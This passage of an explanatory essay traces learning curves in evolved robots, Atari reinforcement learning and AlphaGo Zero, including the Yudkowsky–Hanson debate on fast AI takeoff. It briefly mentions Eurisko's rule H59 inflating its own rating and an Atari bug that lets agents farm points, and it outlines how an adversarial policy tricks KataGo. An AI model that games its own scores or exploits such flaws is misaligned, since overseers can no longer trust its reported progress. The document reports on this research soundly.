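The limbs of the last two machines slipped on the floor because the simulation modelled friction unrealistically. Pusher went more than twice as far as Tetrahedron in simulation, but about 40% less far in reality. Three machines are a small sample, but a learning curve drawn from the simulated scores could have risen from 38 to 85 without any real robot travelling farther.

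Lipson and Pollack called the combination of their design program, conversion program and printer "a primitive replicating robot". They acknowledged that the machines were fairly simple compared with what human engineers build, and that the technology was many steps away from being dangerous. But they wrote that a better understanding of evolution, smaller components, better simulators and printers that could embed circuits might lead to self-sustaining progress, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had called "escape velocity".

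Most of that forecast depended on advances by other people. The robots did not make motors or printers, or change the program that designed the next generation. Eurisko at least altered some of its own rules, but this system had no self-improvement loop.

### How flat the curve became

Cheney and colleagues counted an average of about six segments per creature in Sims's published figures. They cite surveys that found no significant increase in the size or complexity of later evolved robots. In 2024, Mertan and Cheney wrote in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* that evolved soft robots still struggled to surpass the complexity of Sims's first creatures. The average of six is only a rough baseline, because Sims chose which creatures to picture and his program gave a score of zero to any creature with more than a set number of parts.

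Behaviour followed a similar pattern. *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method* (Lessin, Fussell and colleagues, 2015) measured complexity by counting a creature's distinguishable behaviours. Most evolved creatures had only one. Sims's light-followers had perhaps five, and for about two decades other researchers matched that number but did not clearly exceed it.

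Progress flattens within individual runs as well as across versions. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2020) write in *The Dynamic of Body and Brain Co-Evolution* that the chance of further improvement generally drops quickly after a few hundred generations, whereas bacteria in a long-running laboratory experiment have kept gaining fitness for tens of thousands. Sims ran most of his evolutions for only 50 to 100 generations, so observers had little chance to see such a plateau in his results.

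It is less clear that the field made full use of faster computers. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (Strgar, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) lists about fifty earlier experiments and the number of designs each explored in a single run. Sims explored about 30,000. The largest search before 2024 covered at most 600,000, and more than half of the experiments after Sims covered no more than he had. Some researchers used their computing power to train a separate controller for each body, which limited them to a few thousand bodies, and some did not set out to explore widely. Complexity stayed roughly flat while hardware improved, but the number of designs searched grew much less than the hardware would suggest.

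### Why the body settles early

The leading explanation is that body and controller become too specialised for each other. Cheney and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot whose controller applies just enough force at the hip to swing each leg forward. A mutation then makes the legs longer. Longer legs would allow longer strides, but the controller still applies the old amount of force, which is now too little, and the robot stumbles. The algorithm scores it worse than its parent and discards it before the controller can adapt to the longer legs.

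This problem gets worse as a run goes on. Early in a run no controller works well, so changing the body does little harm. Later, almost any change to the body spoils a finely adjusted gait, while small changes to the controller can still help. As a result, the body settles early in the run, and after that only the controller improves.

Cheney and colleagues tested a remedy they call morphological innovation protection ("morphology" means body shape). They evolved soft robots made of up to 125 cubes, some of which acted as muscles, and scored them by distance travelled. Each new robot had a mutation in either its body or its controller, but not both. The program recorded how many generations had passed since each robot's body last changed. A robot could lose its place only to one that travelled further and whose body was at least as new. A new body therefore did not have to compete immediately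 with old bodies whose controllers had had hundreds of generations to adapt.

Each condition had 30 trials of 5,000 generations. Another version protected new controllers instead of new bodies, to check whether the benefit came simply from keeping a more varied population.

| Selection rule | Mean distance of best robot (cube lengths) | New bodies that started worse than their parent and later beat it, per run |
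|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| Protect new controllers | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Protect new bodies | 32.0 | 76.7 |

Without protection, the robots' distance rose only from 21.0 to 21.7 between generations 1,000 and 5,000, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Large changes to their bodies had mostly stopped by generation 50. When new bodies were protected, the distance rose from 25.9 to 32.0 over the same period. Someone watching the unprotected runs might have concluded that such robots could not do much better than 22, which was a good forecast for the original selection rule but about 10 too low once the rule changed.

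Protection needed some adjustment for larger robots. In a robot of up to 1,000 cubes, a mutation could change a few cubes without affecting its movement, and the robot would still count as new. In a harder test with neural-network controllers that responded to feedback, basic protection raised the distance only from 13.9 to 17.2. Counting a body as new only if more than 20% of its cubes had changed raised it to 31.3. The researchers chose the 20% threshold by trying several values.

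The experiment strongly supports the proposed mechanism, at least for soft robots, but it did not produce a rise in complexity. Several of the best protected runs ended with the same simple body, with one front leg and one back leg. Cheney and colleagues called their method only the first of many steps.

Mertan and Cheney later showed more directly that evolving body and controller together misses good bodies. They used flat robots on a grid. In half of the runs, a neural network controlled the robot and evolved along with the body. In the other half, every muscle alternated between expanding and contracting, so only the body could evolve. The robots with this crude controller did better in all four combinations of two grid sizes and two terrains.

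They then took the bodies that had evolved with the crude controller and trained neural networks for them from scratch. In three of the four settings, these robots outperformed the ones whose bodies and networks had evolved together. Retraining networks on the jointly evolved bodies made no significant difference, so the original controllers had already adapted about as well as they could, and the bodies limited the robots' performance.

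But Pagliuca and Nolfi found nearly the opposite. They evolved two standard simulated walkers, letting the lengths, widths and joint limits of the body parts vary by up to 20%. Evolving body and controller together worked better than evolving only a controller for the hand-designed body, and the bodies kept changing throughout the runs. The advantage disappeared when they evolved new controllers from scratch for the evolved bodies, so the benefit had come from body and controller adapting to each other. They got similar results in a further experiment that started with a chain of identical segments and allowed much larger changes in shape.

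Both sets of results can be right. Pagliuca and Nolfi's algorithm adjusted continuous quantities in small steps and could not add or remove parts, whereas a mutation in the soft robots could replace muscle with empty space. Lengthening a leg slightly probably disrupts a gait much less than removing a muscle. If so, Pagliuca and Nolfi were right to conclude that premature settling results from particular encodings and algorithms, not from evolving bodies and controllers together. However, growth in complexity requires new parts, and mutations that add parts are among the most likely to cause premature settling.

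### Rival explanations

Some researchers blame the genetic encoding, the way a genome describes a body. If each mutation can add only one part, a large and well-coordinated body may be very hard to evolve. Encoding can make a large difference to size. By 2003, Hornby and colleagues had used an encoding with repeatedly applied rules to produce robots with up to 349 independently moving joints, according to Strgar and colleagues. But those joints moved in fixed rhythms without sensor input, so the extra parts did not bring more sophisticated behaviour. Sims's encoding already allowed repeated parts, and Cheney and colleagues judged that later work with improved encodings had not obviously surpassed his creatures.

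The search procedure can also favour simple bodies by accident. Lipson and Pollack noticed that on a parallel computer, simpler machines finished their tests sooner and so reproduced more often. Sims's program had a similar bias because it skipped the slowest simulations, and complex creatures tended to take longer to simulate. Neither bias explains the field's plateau, but both would have reduced the size of the creatures that people based their expectations on.

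Simple tasks may not reward complexity, because a few blocks are enough to cross a flat floor. The best evidence for this comes from Auerbach and Bongard, who evolved creatures in a wide range of environments. According to *Environmental regulation using Plasticoding for the evolution of robots* (2020), their results show that more complex environments might lead to more complex bodies. In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) used an algorithm that evolves obstacle courses along with the walkers and keeps the courses that are neither too easy nor too hard. The walkers' bodies stayed more varied than in populations that trained on flat ground or on a hand-made series of courses. But every walker had two legs with two segments each, so the bodies could vary in their proportions but could not become more complex.

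Harder terrain does not always help joint evolution. Mertan and Cheney's second terrain was an uneven, moving bridge, and joint evolution fell behind there just as it did on flat ground. They suspect that walking on such a surface is not fundamentally different from walking on flat ground.

Evidence also suggests that evolving a complex controller is difficult even when the body never changes. In *Sooner than Expected*, Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016) gave a simulated agent the task of alternately walking uphill to a high point and downhill to a low point. Each half is easy to evolve separately, and the combination needs only one bit of memory to record the current direction. The researchers solved the task with a small neural network they wrote by hand, but evolution failed to find a solution with either of two kinds of network and several scoring rules, with 30 runs for each combination.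 They claimed that every evolutionary method will fail unless it encourages separate modules or protects already evolved skills. That goes well beyond what their experiments could establish, but the failures suggest that protecting new bodies would not be enough to produce complex behaviour.

Lessin and colleagues had already tried protecting skills. Human experts wrote a syllabus for the creature, which first learned to move forward and turn left and right, then combined these skills to approach a light, and eventually learned to choose between attacking and retreating. After each lesson, the program locked the part of the controller that performed the new skill, so that later mutations could use it but not damage it. The creature showed roughly twice as many behaviours as earlier creatures, ending a twenty-year plateau. Because the experts chose the sequence of goals, the gain is not evidence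 that evolution would have kept improving the creatures unaided.

### More designs, smaller bodies

To test a larger search, Strgar and colleagues evolved a population of 10,000 simulated robots for 1,000 generations. Each run explored about ten million designs, more than 300 times as many as Sims explored. The robots were flat lattices of springs, some of which acted as motors. Each new body received a random neural network and 35 rounds of training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network in the direction that most improves the score, before the program compared it with other robots. Like protection, this training gave a new body a chance to acquire a suitable controller.

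Fitness kept improving over the 1,000 generations. Even at the end of evolution, the robots hardly moved before training, so evolution had produced bodies for which training worked better, rather than bodies that moved well under any controller.

The robots also became much smaller. On flat ground, the average number of springs fell from 176 to 63, and the number in the largest robots fell from about 363 to 84. Strgar and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Size and fitness were almost unrelated in the first generation, but even a slight advantage for small bodies could add up over time. Large bodies may also have needed more mutations to gain a useful feature such as a leg. Some populations got stuck for a while on tall robots that scored well by toppling over. The share of springs that acted as motors rose from 49% to 72%, so the robots lost passive material faster than motors.

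The robots in these runs travelled further but ended up with fewer parts. An engineer who removed most of a machine's parts and made it faster would call that progress. Complexity is a poor measure of how well an algorithm designs walking robots, because the algorithm selects for distance and complexity has no value in itself. It is a fairer test of the hope that evolution would keep producing richer bodies and behaviour until something like intelligence appeared, because that hope was about complexity. The evidence up to 2024 gives it little support.

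Even then, the result depends on what one counts. The number of segments seems to have plateaued after 1994, the number of joints reached a high point in 2003, and the number of behaviours roughly doubled once people supplied a syllabus. Strgar and colleagues report 453 motors for their own study, but that is the most the lattice allowed, not the number in a typical evolved robot. The physical robot they built came from separate runs in which the simulated design had at most two motors. It moved 0.8 body lengths in five cycles, slightly more than the 0.6 predicted by the simulation.

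Performance on a shared task would be a better measure than any of these counts. But Pagliuca and Nolfi point out that results are hard to compare because each study uses its own problem and its own kind of robot. Cheney and colleagues add that many researchers have seen joint evolution stall but few have published the failures. The field has no common scale for measuring how much evolved robots have improved since Sims, though it has plenty of curves for individual runs.

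## Atari games: a rising average and the games that stayed near zero

Atari games gave researchers something evolved robotics lacked, a common scale for comparing programs across years. The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets a program play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, used it to show that one learning method could go from random play to beating people at several games. Average scores then rose for years, while scores on a few games stayed at or near zero.

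### How deep Q-learning works

DeepMind's method was a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called it a deep Q-network, or DQN. A neural network received the last four screens as pixels and estimated, for each possible action, how much reward would follow. This estimate is written Q(s, a), for action a in situation s. Training moved it towards

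r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the action, s′ is the situation that follows, the maximum is over the next possible actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A reward therefore raises the estimate for the action just before it, then for the action before that, and so on backwards. DQN stored its most recent million frames and trained on random samples of them, so it could learn from the same reward many times. It took random actions to find rewards, and the share of these actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.

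DQN learns quickly when points come often. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, even random play scores about one point per game. After 10 million frames, or about two days of continuous play, DQN averaged 168, compared with 31 for a human expert. DQN beat the expert at three of the seven games in the 2013 study. But at Seaquest it scored 1,705 against the expert's 28,010, and Mnih and colleagues explained that such games need strategies that extend over long periods.

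Montezuma's Revenge is much harder. The player explores an underground pyramid and has to reach a key to score the first points, which takes about 70 decisions according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). Until the program reaches a reward, the formula has nothing to pass backwards. Suppose, for illustration, that a random action has an 80% chance of being good enough at each decision. The program would then reach a reward three decisions away in about half of all attempts, but one 70 decisions away only once in six million. A run of 200 million frames, the standard length from 2015, has room for about 700,000 such attempts, because the program makes one decision every four frames.

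Even where DQN found rewards, one of its learning curves could mislead. Mnih and colleagues noted that average scores jumped around during training and suggested the network's own predicted reward as a more stable measure. It rose fairly smoothly in all seven games. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) found that the predictions were too high in all 49 games tested. Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the predictions rose sharply while the scores fell. The rising worth of Eurisko's rule H59 had been misleading in the same way.

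### How the average hid the worst games

In February 2015 DeepMind published its DQN agent's results for 49 Atari games in *Nature*. DeepMind scaled the scores so that random play was 0% and a professional games tester's play was 100%. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula as 100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random).

DQN scored above the tester in 23 games and reached at least 75% of the tester's level in 29. Gibney (2015), in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, wrote that it could beat a professional in more than half of the games, which is true only if reaching 75% of the tester's level counts as beating them. Its best result was 2,539% of the tester's level, in Video Pinball, and it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

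Van Hasselt and colleagues then reduced the overestimation with Double DQN, which uses one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value. The table compares DQN and Double DQN on the average measures, on Video Pinball and on DQN's five worst games.

| | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 49 games | 241% | 330% |
| Median of 49 games | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Video Pinball | 2,539% | 5,165% |
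| Asteroids | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| Frostbite | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Gravitar | 5.4% | −0.1% |
| Private Eye | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% | 0% |

The mean rose by more than a third, although none of the five worst games improved. Video Pinball alone accounts for 60% of the rise. The human tester barely beat random play in that game, by 17,298 points to 16,257, so every further 1,041 points added another 100% to the game's normalized score. The median is not sensitive to such extremes, but the 24 lowest of the 49 scores could all be zero without changing it.

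Later systems widened the gap. *Rainbow* (2017), which combined several improvements to DQN, reached a median of 223% over 57 games. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it, reached a median of 2,382%. That is roughly 25 times DQN's median, though the games and test conditions differed somewhat. MuZero still scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and in Pitfall!, a game about crossing a hazardous jungle.

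In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) capped each game's score at 100% before taking the mean, so a huge score in one game could not make up for a zero in another. Of the six systems they compared, MuZero had the highest ordinary mean and median but the lowest capped mean, at 90%.

Rare rewards do not explain every low score. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports scores below 5% for DQN and four later variants in Asteroids, a game where random play earns hundreds of points. Across the same five systems, scores in Asterix went from 50% to 4,520%.

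### What people inferred

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, said in Popular Science's *Google’s New AI Plays Atari Games As Well As You Can* that the ultimate goal was "smart, general purpose machines". He thought these were "many decades off", but called DQN the "first significant rung of the ladder". He also imagined that similar software would soon be able to plan a trip to Europe on request. A newspaper story, *Google develops computer program capable of learning tasks independently*, suggested that the same approach could power self-driving cars and do research in fields from climate change to cosmology. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and had no part in the work, called it "just the beginning" in an email.

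These people were impressed mainly by the range of games one method could learn, and none of them extended a curve to predict when general intelligence would arrive. Hassabis was right that assistants would plan trips, but the ones that do so today are built on language models, which learn mostly from text.

Researchers had already misjudged TD-Gammon, the earlier system that DQN took as its starting point. TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in the 1990s. According to Mnih and colleagues, early attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many people decided that the approach worked only in backgammon.

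Some forecasts for Atari were also too pessimistic. In a 2016 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine-learning researchers gave AI a 50% chance of beating the human benchmark across the Atari games by late 2033, but it did so in March 2020.

### How the hard games gave way

One way around the missing rewards was to start training from points in the game that people had already reached. Hosu and Rebedea (2016) did this for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*. Scores improved substantially, but the program no longer had to reach those points itself.

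Other researchers gave programs an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching something new. A simple version counts visits to each situation and gives a smaller bonus each time. But a program rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced the pseudo-count, which is calculated from a model of how likely each screen is. Suppose one of the 100 screens seen so far resembled the current one. Adding the current screen raises the estimated probability from 1/100 to 2/101, and the pseudo-count calculated from those two probabilities is one. Pseudo-counts brought the first substantial progress on Montezuma's Revenge, according to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017).

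Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a simpler test of novelty. They trained one network to predict the output of another with fixed random weights. Predictions are poor for unfamiliar screens and improve with repetition, so the error can serve as the bonus. Their agent was the first to beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and it occasionally finished the first level. By early 2019 the best methods of this kind averaged about 11,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge, according to *Go-Explore* (2019), but their scores in Pitfall! remained at zero.

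Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that such agents forget how to get back to promising places, or wander off course because they keep trying random actions on the way. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has visited:

1. It shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats screens with the same image as one place.
2. It picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has visited less often.
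3. It returns there directly by restoring a saved state of the game.
4. It takes random actions for up to 100 steps and adds any new places to the archive, along with the route to each.
5. In a second phase, a neural network learns to play from the best routes, in a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous action. This stops it from simply memorising a sequence of moves.

Go-Explore still explored at random, as DQN had, but it didn't have to start from the beginning each time. In the illustration above, reaching a key 70 decisions away took six million attempts on average. If the program can save its progress every ten decisions, each stretch takes about nine attempts and the whole route about 65. Real games have dead ends, so the actual reduction is smaller.

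DeepMind developed Agent57 to address the same problem. It built on an earlier agent called Never Give Up, which received a bonus for novelty both within a single game and over all of training. Never Give Up did well on several hard games but poorly on some that other agents had mastered. Agent57 learned 32 ways of playing, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and a separate procedure chose among them based on the scores they earned. It also used separate networks for the game's rewards and the novelty bonus.

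The 32 ways of playing also differed in γ, which ranged from 0.99 to 0.9999. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004% of its value, and at 0.9999 it counts for 90%. The difference matters in Skiing, where the reward comes only at the end of the run. Using the high value in every game made learning unstable, so Agent57 chose it only where it helped.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Frames of play |
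|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | |
| MuZero (2019) | 0 | 0 | |
| Go-Explore (2020) | 43,791 | 6,954 | about 30 billion |
| Go-Explore, told what to track | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | 20 to 25 billion |
| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 | 18,756 | tens of billions |

These results took enormous amounts of play. Go-Explore used 30 billion frames, about 16 years of play at normal speed, including ten exploration runs of 2 billion frames each. In the higher-scoring version, the researchers used knowledge of the particular game to define places by room, position, level and keys held. Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion, or 41 years of play, to pass it in Skiing, the last of the 57.

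Ecoffet and colleagues objected that DeepMind had tested Agent57 in an easier, mostly deterministic version of the games. But their own method, Go-Explore, relied on restoring saved states, which is impossible outside a simulator. A variant that had to play its way back to each place still scored 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge, though it also used knowledge about the game.

The human benchmark was also low. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) proposed measuring agents against world records instead. Agent57's score in Montezuma's Revenge was about twice the average human's but less than 1% of the 1.2 million world record.

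Even so, the plateau had ended, and extending either curve would have given the wrong forecast. The rising median suggested that further improvements of the same kind would solve the hard games, but MuZero still scored zero on hard games despite having a higher median than Agent57. A forecast of continued zeros would have missed the effect of novelty bonuses, archives and longer planning horizons. The work that raised the average did contribute, since Agent57 still used a descendant of deep Q-learning, but it wasn't enough for the hardest games.

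The survey respondents' predicted date for the Atari milestone was more than thirteen years too late, but this does not show that they were pessimistic in general. They expected about four of the survey's milestones to be reached by the start of 2022, and two were, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### The hard games since 2020

The amount of play needed has since fallen sharply. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) described MEME, a successor to Agent57 that beat the human benchmark in all 57 games within about 390 million frames. That is still about 75 days of play, whereas the human expert in the 2013 study had practised each game for about two hours.

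Gains in efficiency can also hide stalled games. In *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021), a modified Rainbow nearly matched the original's median human-normalized score (206% compared with 231%) with a twentieth of the training. But it beat the human score in no more games than the original did (39 of 53, compared with 40).

The hardest games remain difficult for agents that play less. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods based on novelty or curiosity still score nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. The paper's method made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. A reimplementation of Never Give Up had not scored by 50 million steps, although Never Give Up was designed for far longer runs.

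Rising scores in this game also need checking, because an agent can gain points without exploring any further. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a newly discovered bug that lets a player exchange a key for points without opening a door. The first key eventually reappears, so an agent can repeat this forever.

In October 2026 Lintunen and Machado tested a new agent, Wayfarer, on ten of the hardest games. It discovers skills such as moving right and climbing down a ladder, and can then choose a whole skill as a single decision. This shortens the route to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge from about 70 decisions to a handful. After 200 million frames, as much play as DQN had in 2015, Wayfarer's median was 69% of the human score. It beat the other agents in the comparison at Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Pitfall! it learned to cross a deadly puddle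 and climb out of holes, but none of the agents finished with a score above zero.

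## AlphaGo Zero: three days to superhuman Go, and what was inferred

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Every game has a winner, so a program always has a result to learn from, unlike an Atari agent that never reaches the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. Within days of the announcement, people were debating what this speed implied for AI in general.

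### How the training loop works

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, combined one neural network with a tree search, a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves and replies. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. Training repeats these steps:

1. Before each move, the search runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and keeps taking the move with the highest Q + U until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. Q is the average value of the positions found so far after that move. U is c · P · √N / (1 + n), where P is the network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The search therefore starts with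 moves that the network rates as likely, then shifts towards moves that turn out well.
2. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually select much stronger moves than the network alone. The program picks its move from π and plays the game to the end.
3. The rules determine the winner, recorded as z = 1 or z = −1.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities p towards π and its value v towards z, by reducing (z − v)² − Σ π log p plus a small penalty on large weights.
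5. The updated network guides the next searches.

Suppose the network gives a move a 10% probability, but the search finds that the move captures a large group of stones. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go to that move, its training target becomes 75%. The next search in a similar position will start with a better suggestion and can look further ahead.

This loop keeps producing a training signal at every level of skill. The opponent is always about equally strong, so the network both wins and loses. A beginner who played only a champion would lose every game and learn little. The search also remained much stronger than the network it was training. At the end of the longer training run, the network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice and 5,185 when it searched.

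The signal was reliable because the rules of Go determined every result. Eurisko's rule H59 had inflated its own rating, but AlphaGo Zero's network had no way to alter the score. A new network also had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate training games. An equally strong network would pass that test by luck only about 2% of the time.

AlphaGo Zero improved itself in a narrow sense, since each round changed the network that played the next one. This loop did not change the network's design or the learning procedure, which people had chosen. People also re-optimised the search settings between the two training runs.

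### The two learning curves

Both runs started from random play.

| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Size of network (residual blocks) | 20 | 40 |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Final match | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero took less than 24 hours to overtake a network of the same design trained on human games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which was rated 3,739. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating above 4,000 by the end of the run, compared with about 3,700 for Ke Jie, the best human player.

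The 40-day run slowed down much more. It took 21 days to pass AlphaGo Master, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero finished at 5,185, so it gained about 330 points in its last 19 days, or 17 per day. In the second half of the three-day run, it had gained at least 170 per day. The comparison is rough, because the networks differed and the final ratings come from games with more thinking time. Still, extending the earlier rate to day 40 would have predicted a rating above 10,000.

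Go players noticed the slowdown at once. In the Life in 19x19 forum thread *AlphaGo Zero*, one pointed out that the curve began to flatten at around AlphaGo Lee's level and rose quite slowly after about day 15. The curve also jumped twice late in training, around days 33 and 36. Another member suggested that DeepMind had reduced the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network. The published schedule doesn't fit this explanation, because its last reduction comes after 600,000 steps, or about day 8 if training ran at an even pace.

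AlphaGo Zero's rating should be read with some care because it comes entirely from games against other programs. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against two human professionals to anchor the scale, and said AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. Among the programs, the ratings predicted results well. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master implies about 87 wins in 100 games, and it won 89.

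### Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been debating since 2008 whether AI would "foom". Yudkowsky used the word to mean that one AI would improve itself and, within weeks or even hours, become far more intelligent than anything else. Hanson expected AI to grow through many systems and companies that trade with and learn from each other.

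In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that events in Go were much more surprising on Hanson's view than on his own. Hanson thought that accumulated human knowledge mattered more than a system's design, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better. Hanson also expected AI to need components from a market of suppliers, but a single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing all of them. Yudkowsky reasoned that if progress could be this fast without an AI that redesigns itself, the case for fast gains was already strong before considering self-improvement. He did not extend AlphaGo Zero's curve to general intelligence, and he said the program clearly wasn't a general AI.

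Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He answered that people had the same closed system and took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days.

Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. But most software has to combine such tools, and managing the resulting complexity is usually the main difficulty. Hanson therefore thought the best evidence about how much complexity general intelligence needs would come from systems with broad abilities, such as the human brain. He thought one narrow system that relied mainly on one tool provided little evidence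 either way.

### How well the premises hold up

Yudkowsky was right that a program could reach the top of Go without human games. The network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did (54% against 49%) but played much worse. However, most of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee did not require discarding human knowledge. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some hand-made features. It was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, compared with 1,446 for AlphaGo Zero. This supports Yudkowsky's view that design matters a great deal, but gives less support to his claim that the accumulated human skills were worthless.

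Human knowledge can also save computing power. AlphaGo Zero was slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners. KataGo, a later open-source program, has a hand-made input that marks stones at risk from a ladder. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that this and other changes made KataGo far more efficient than earlier open programs, but does not say how much of the gain came from Go knowledge.

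DeepMind's lead was short. The writer Henrik Karlsson dates Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, to about 18 months after AlphaGo, or around the end of 2017. Another open program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. By 2019 KataGo had beaten both programs after 513 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Later KataGo networks, trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, are stronger still. So within Go, people who expected more self-play to keep adding strength were right, although the extra strength took about thirty times as much training. Other groups caught up partly because DeepMind had published its method, so the episode is weak evidence of how long a more secretive laboratory could have stayed ahead.

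The argument about speed depends on which learning curve is used. A single run took days to cross the human range, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) finds that successive programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend across programs and predicted superhuman Go in four years, only about a year too early.

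The final stretch was nevertheless unusually fast. AlphaGo's rating rose by about 2,000 points between the version that beat the European champion in October 2015 and AlphaGo Zero. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018 larger than ten years of earlier progress. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a "lump" in the record, but argued that computing had produced lumps of this size for 70 years without any of them leading to general intelligence.

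The three-day figure also depends on hardware. McAllester (2020), in the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, estimates that the run fitted about eight years of thinking time into three days by doing roughly a thousand games' worth of work in parallel. AlphaGo Zero used 64 graphics processors just to train its network. The 4 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, that Yudkowsky cited were the hardware for playing a match. The amount of hardware matters because the sudden takeoff that *Foom & Doom 1* describes, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, is supposed to need very little computing power.

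AlphaGo Zero also looks slower if one counts games instead of days. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that a person who played two games a day for 60 years would play about 44,000. By that estimate, the three-day run contained more than a hundred lifetimes of play. (Others objected that strong players improve mainly by analysing games and solving problems, so the number of games says little about how efficiently people learn.)

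### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Wang and colleagues showed that a rating 1,500 points above the best human doesn't imply that a person would almost never win. They trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, which learns by the same kind of self-play as AlphaGo Zero. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo still rates it as safe. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo's search ran for ten million steps per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Most amateurs can beat the adversary because it otherwise plays badly. Human experts also learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman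 programs.

AlphaGo Zero itself is not available for such tests. But Timbers and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, won 65% of games against a replica of its successor, AlphaZero, which was playing at least at the level of a leading professional.

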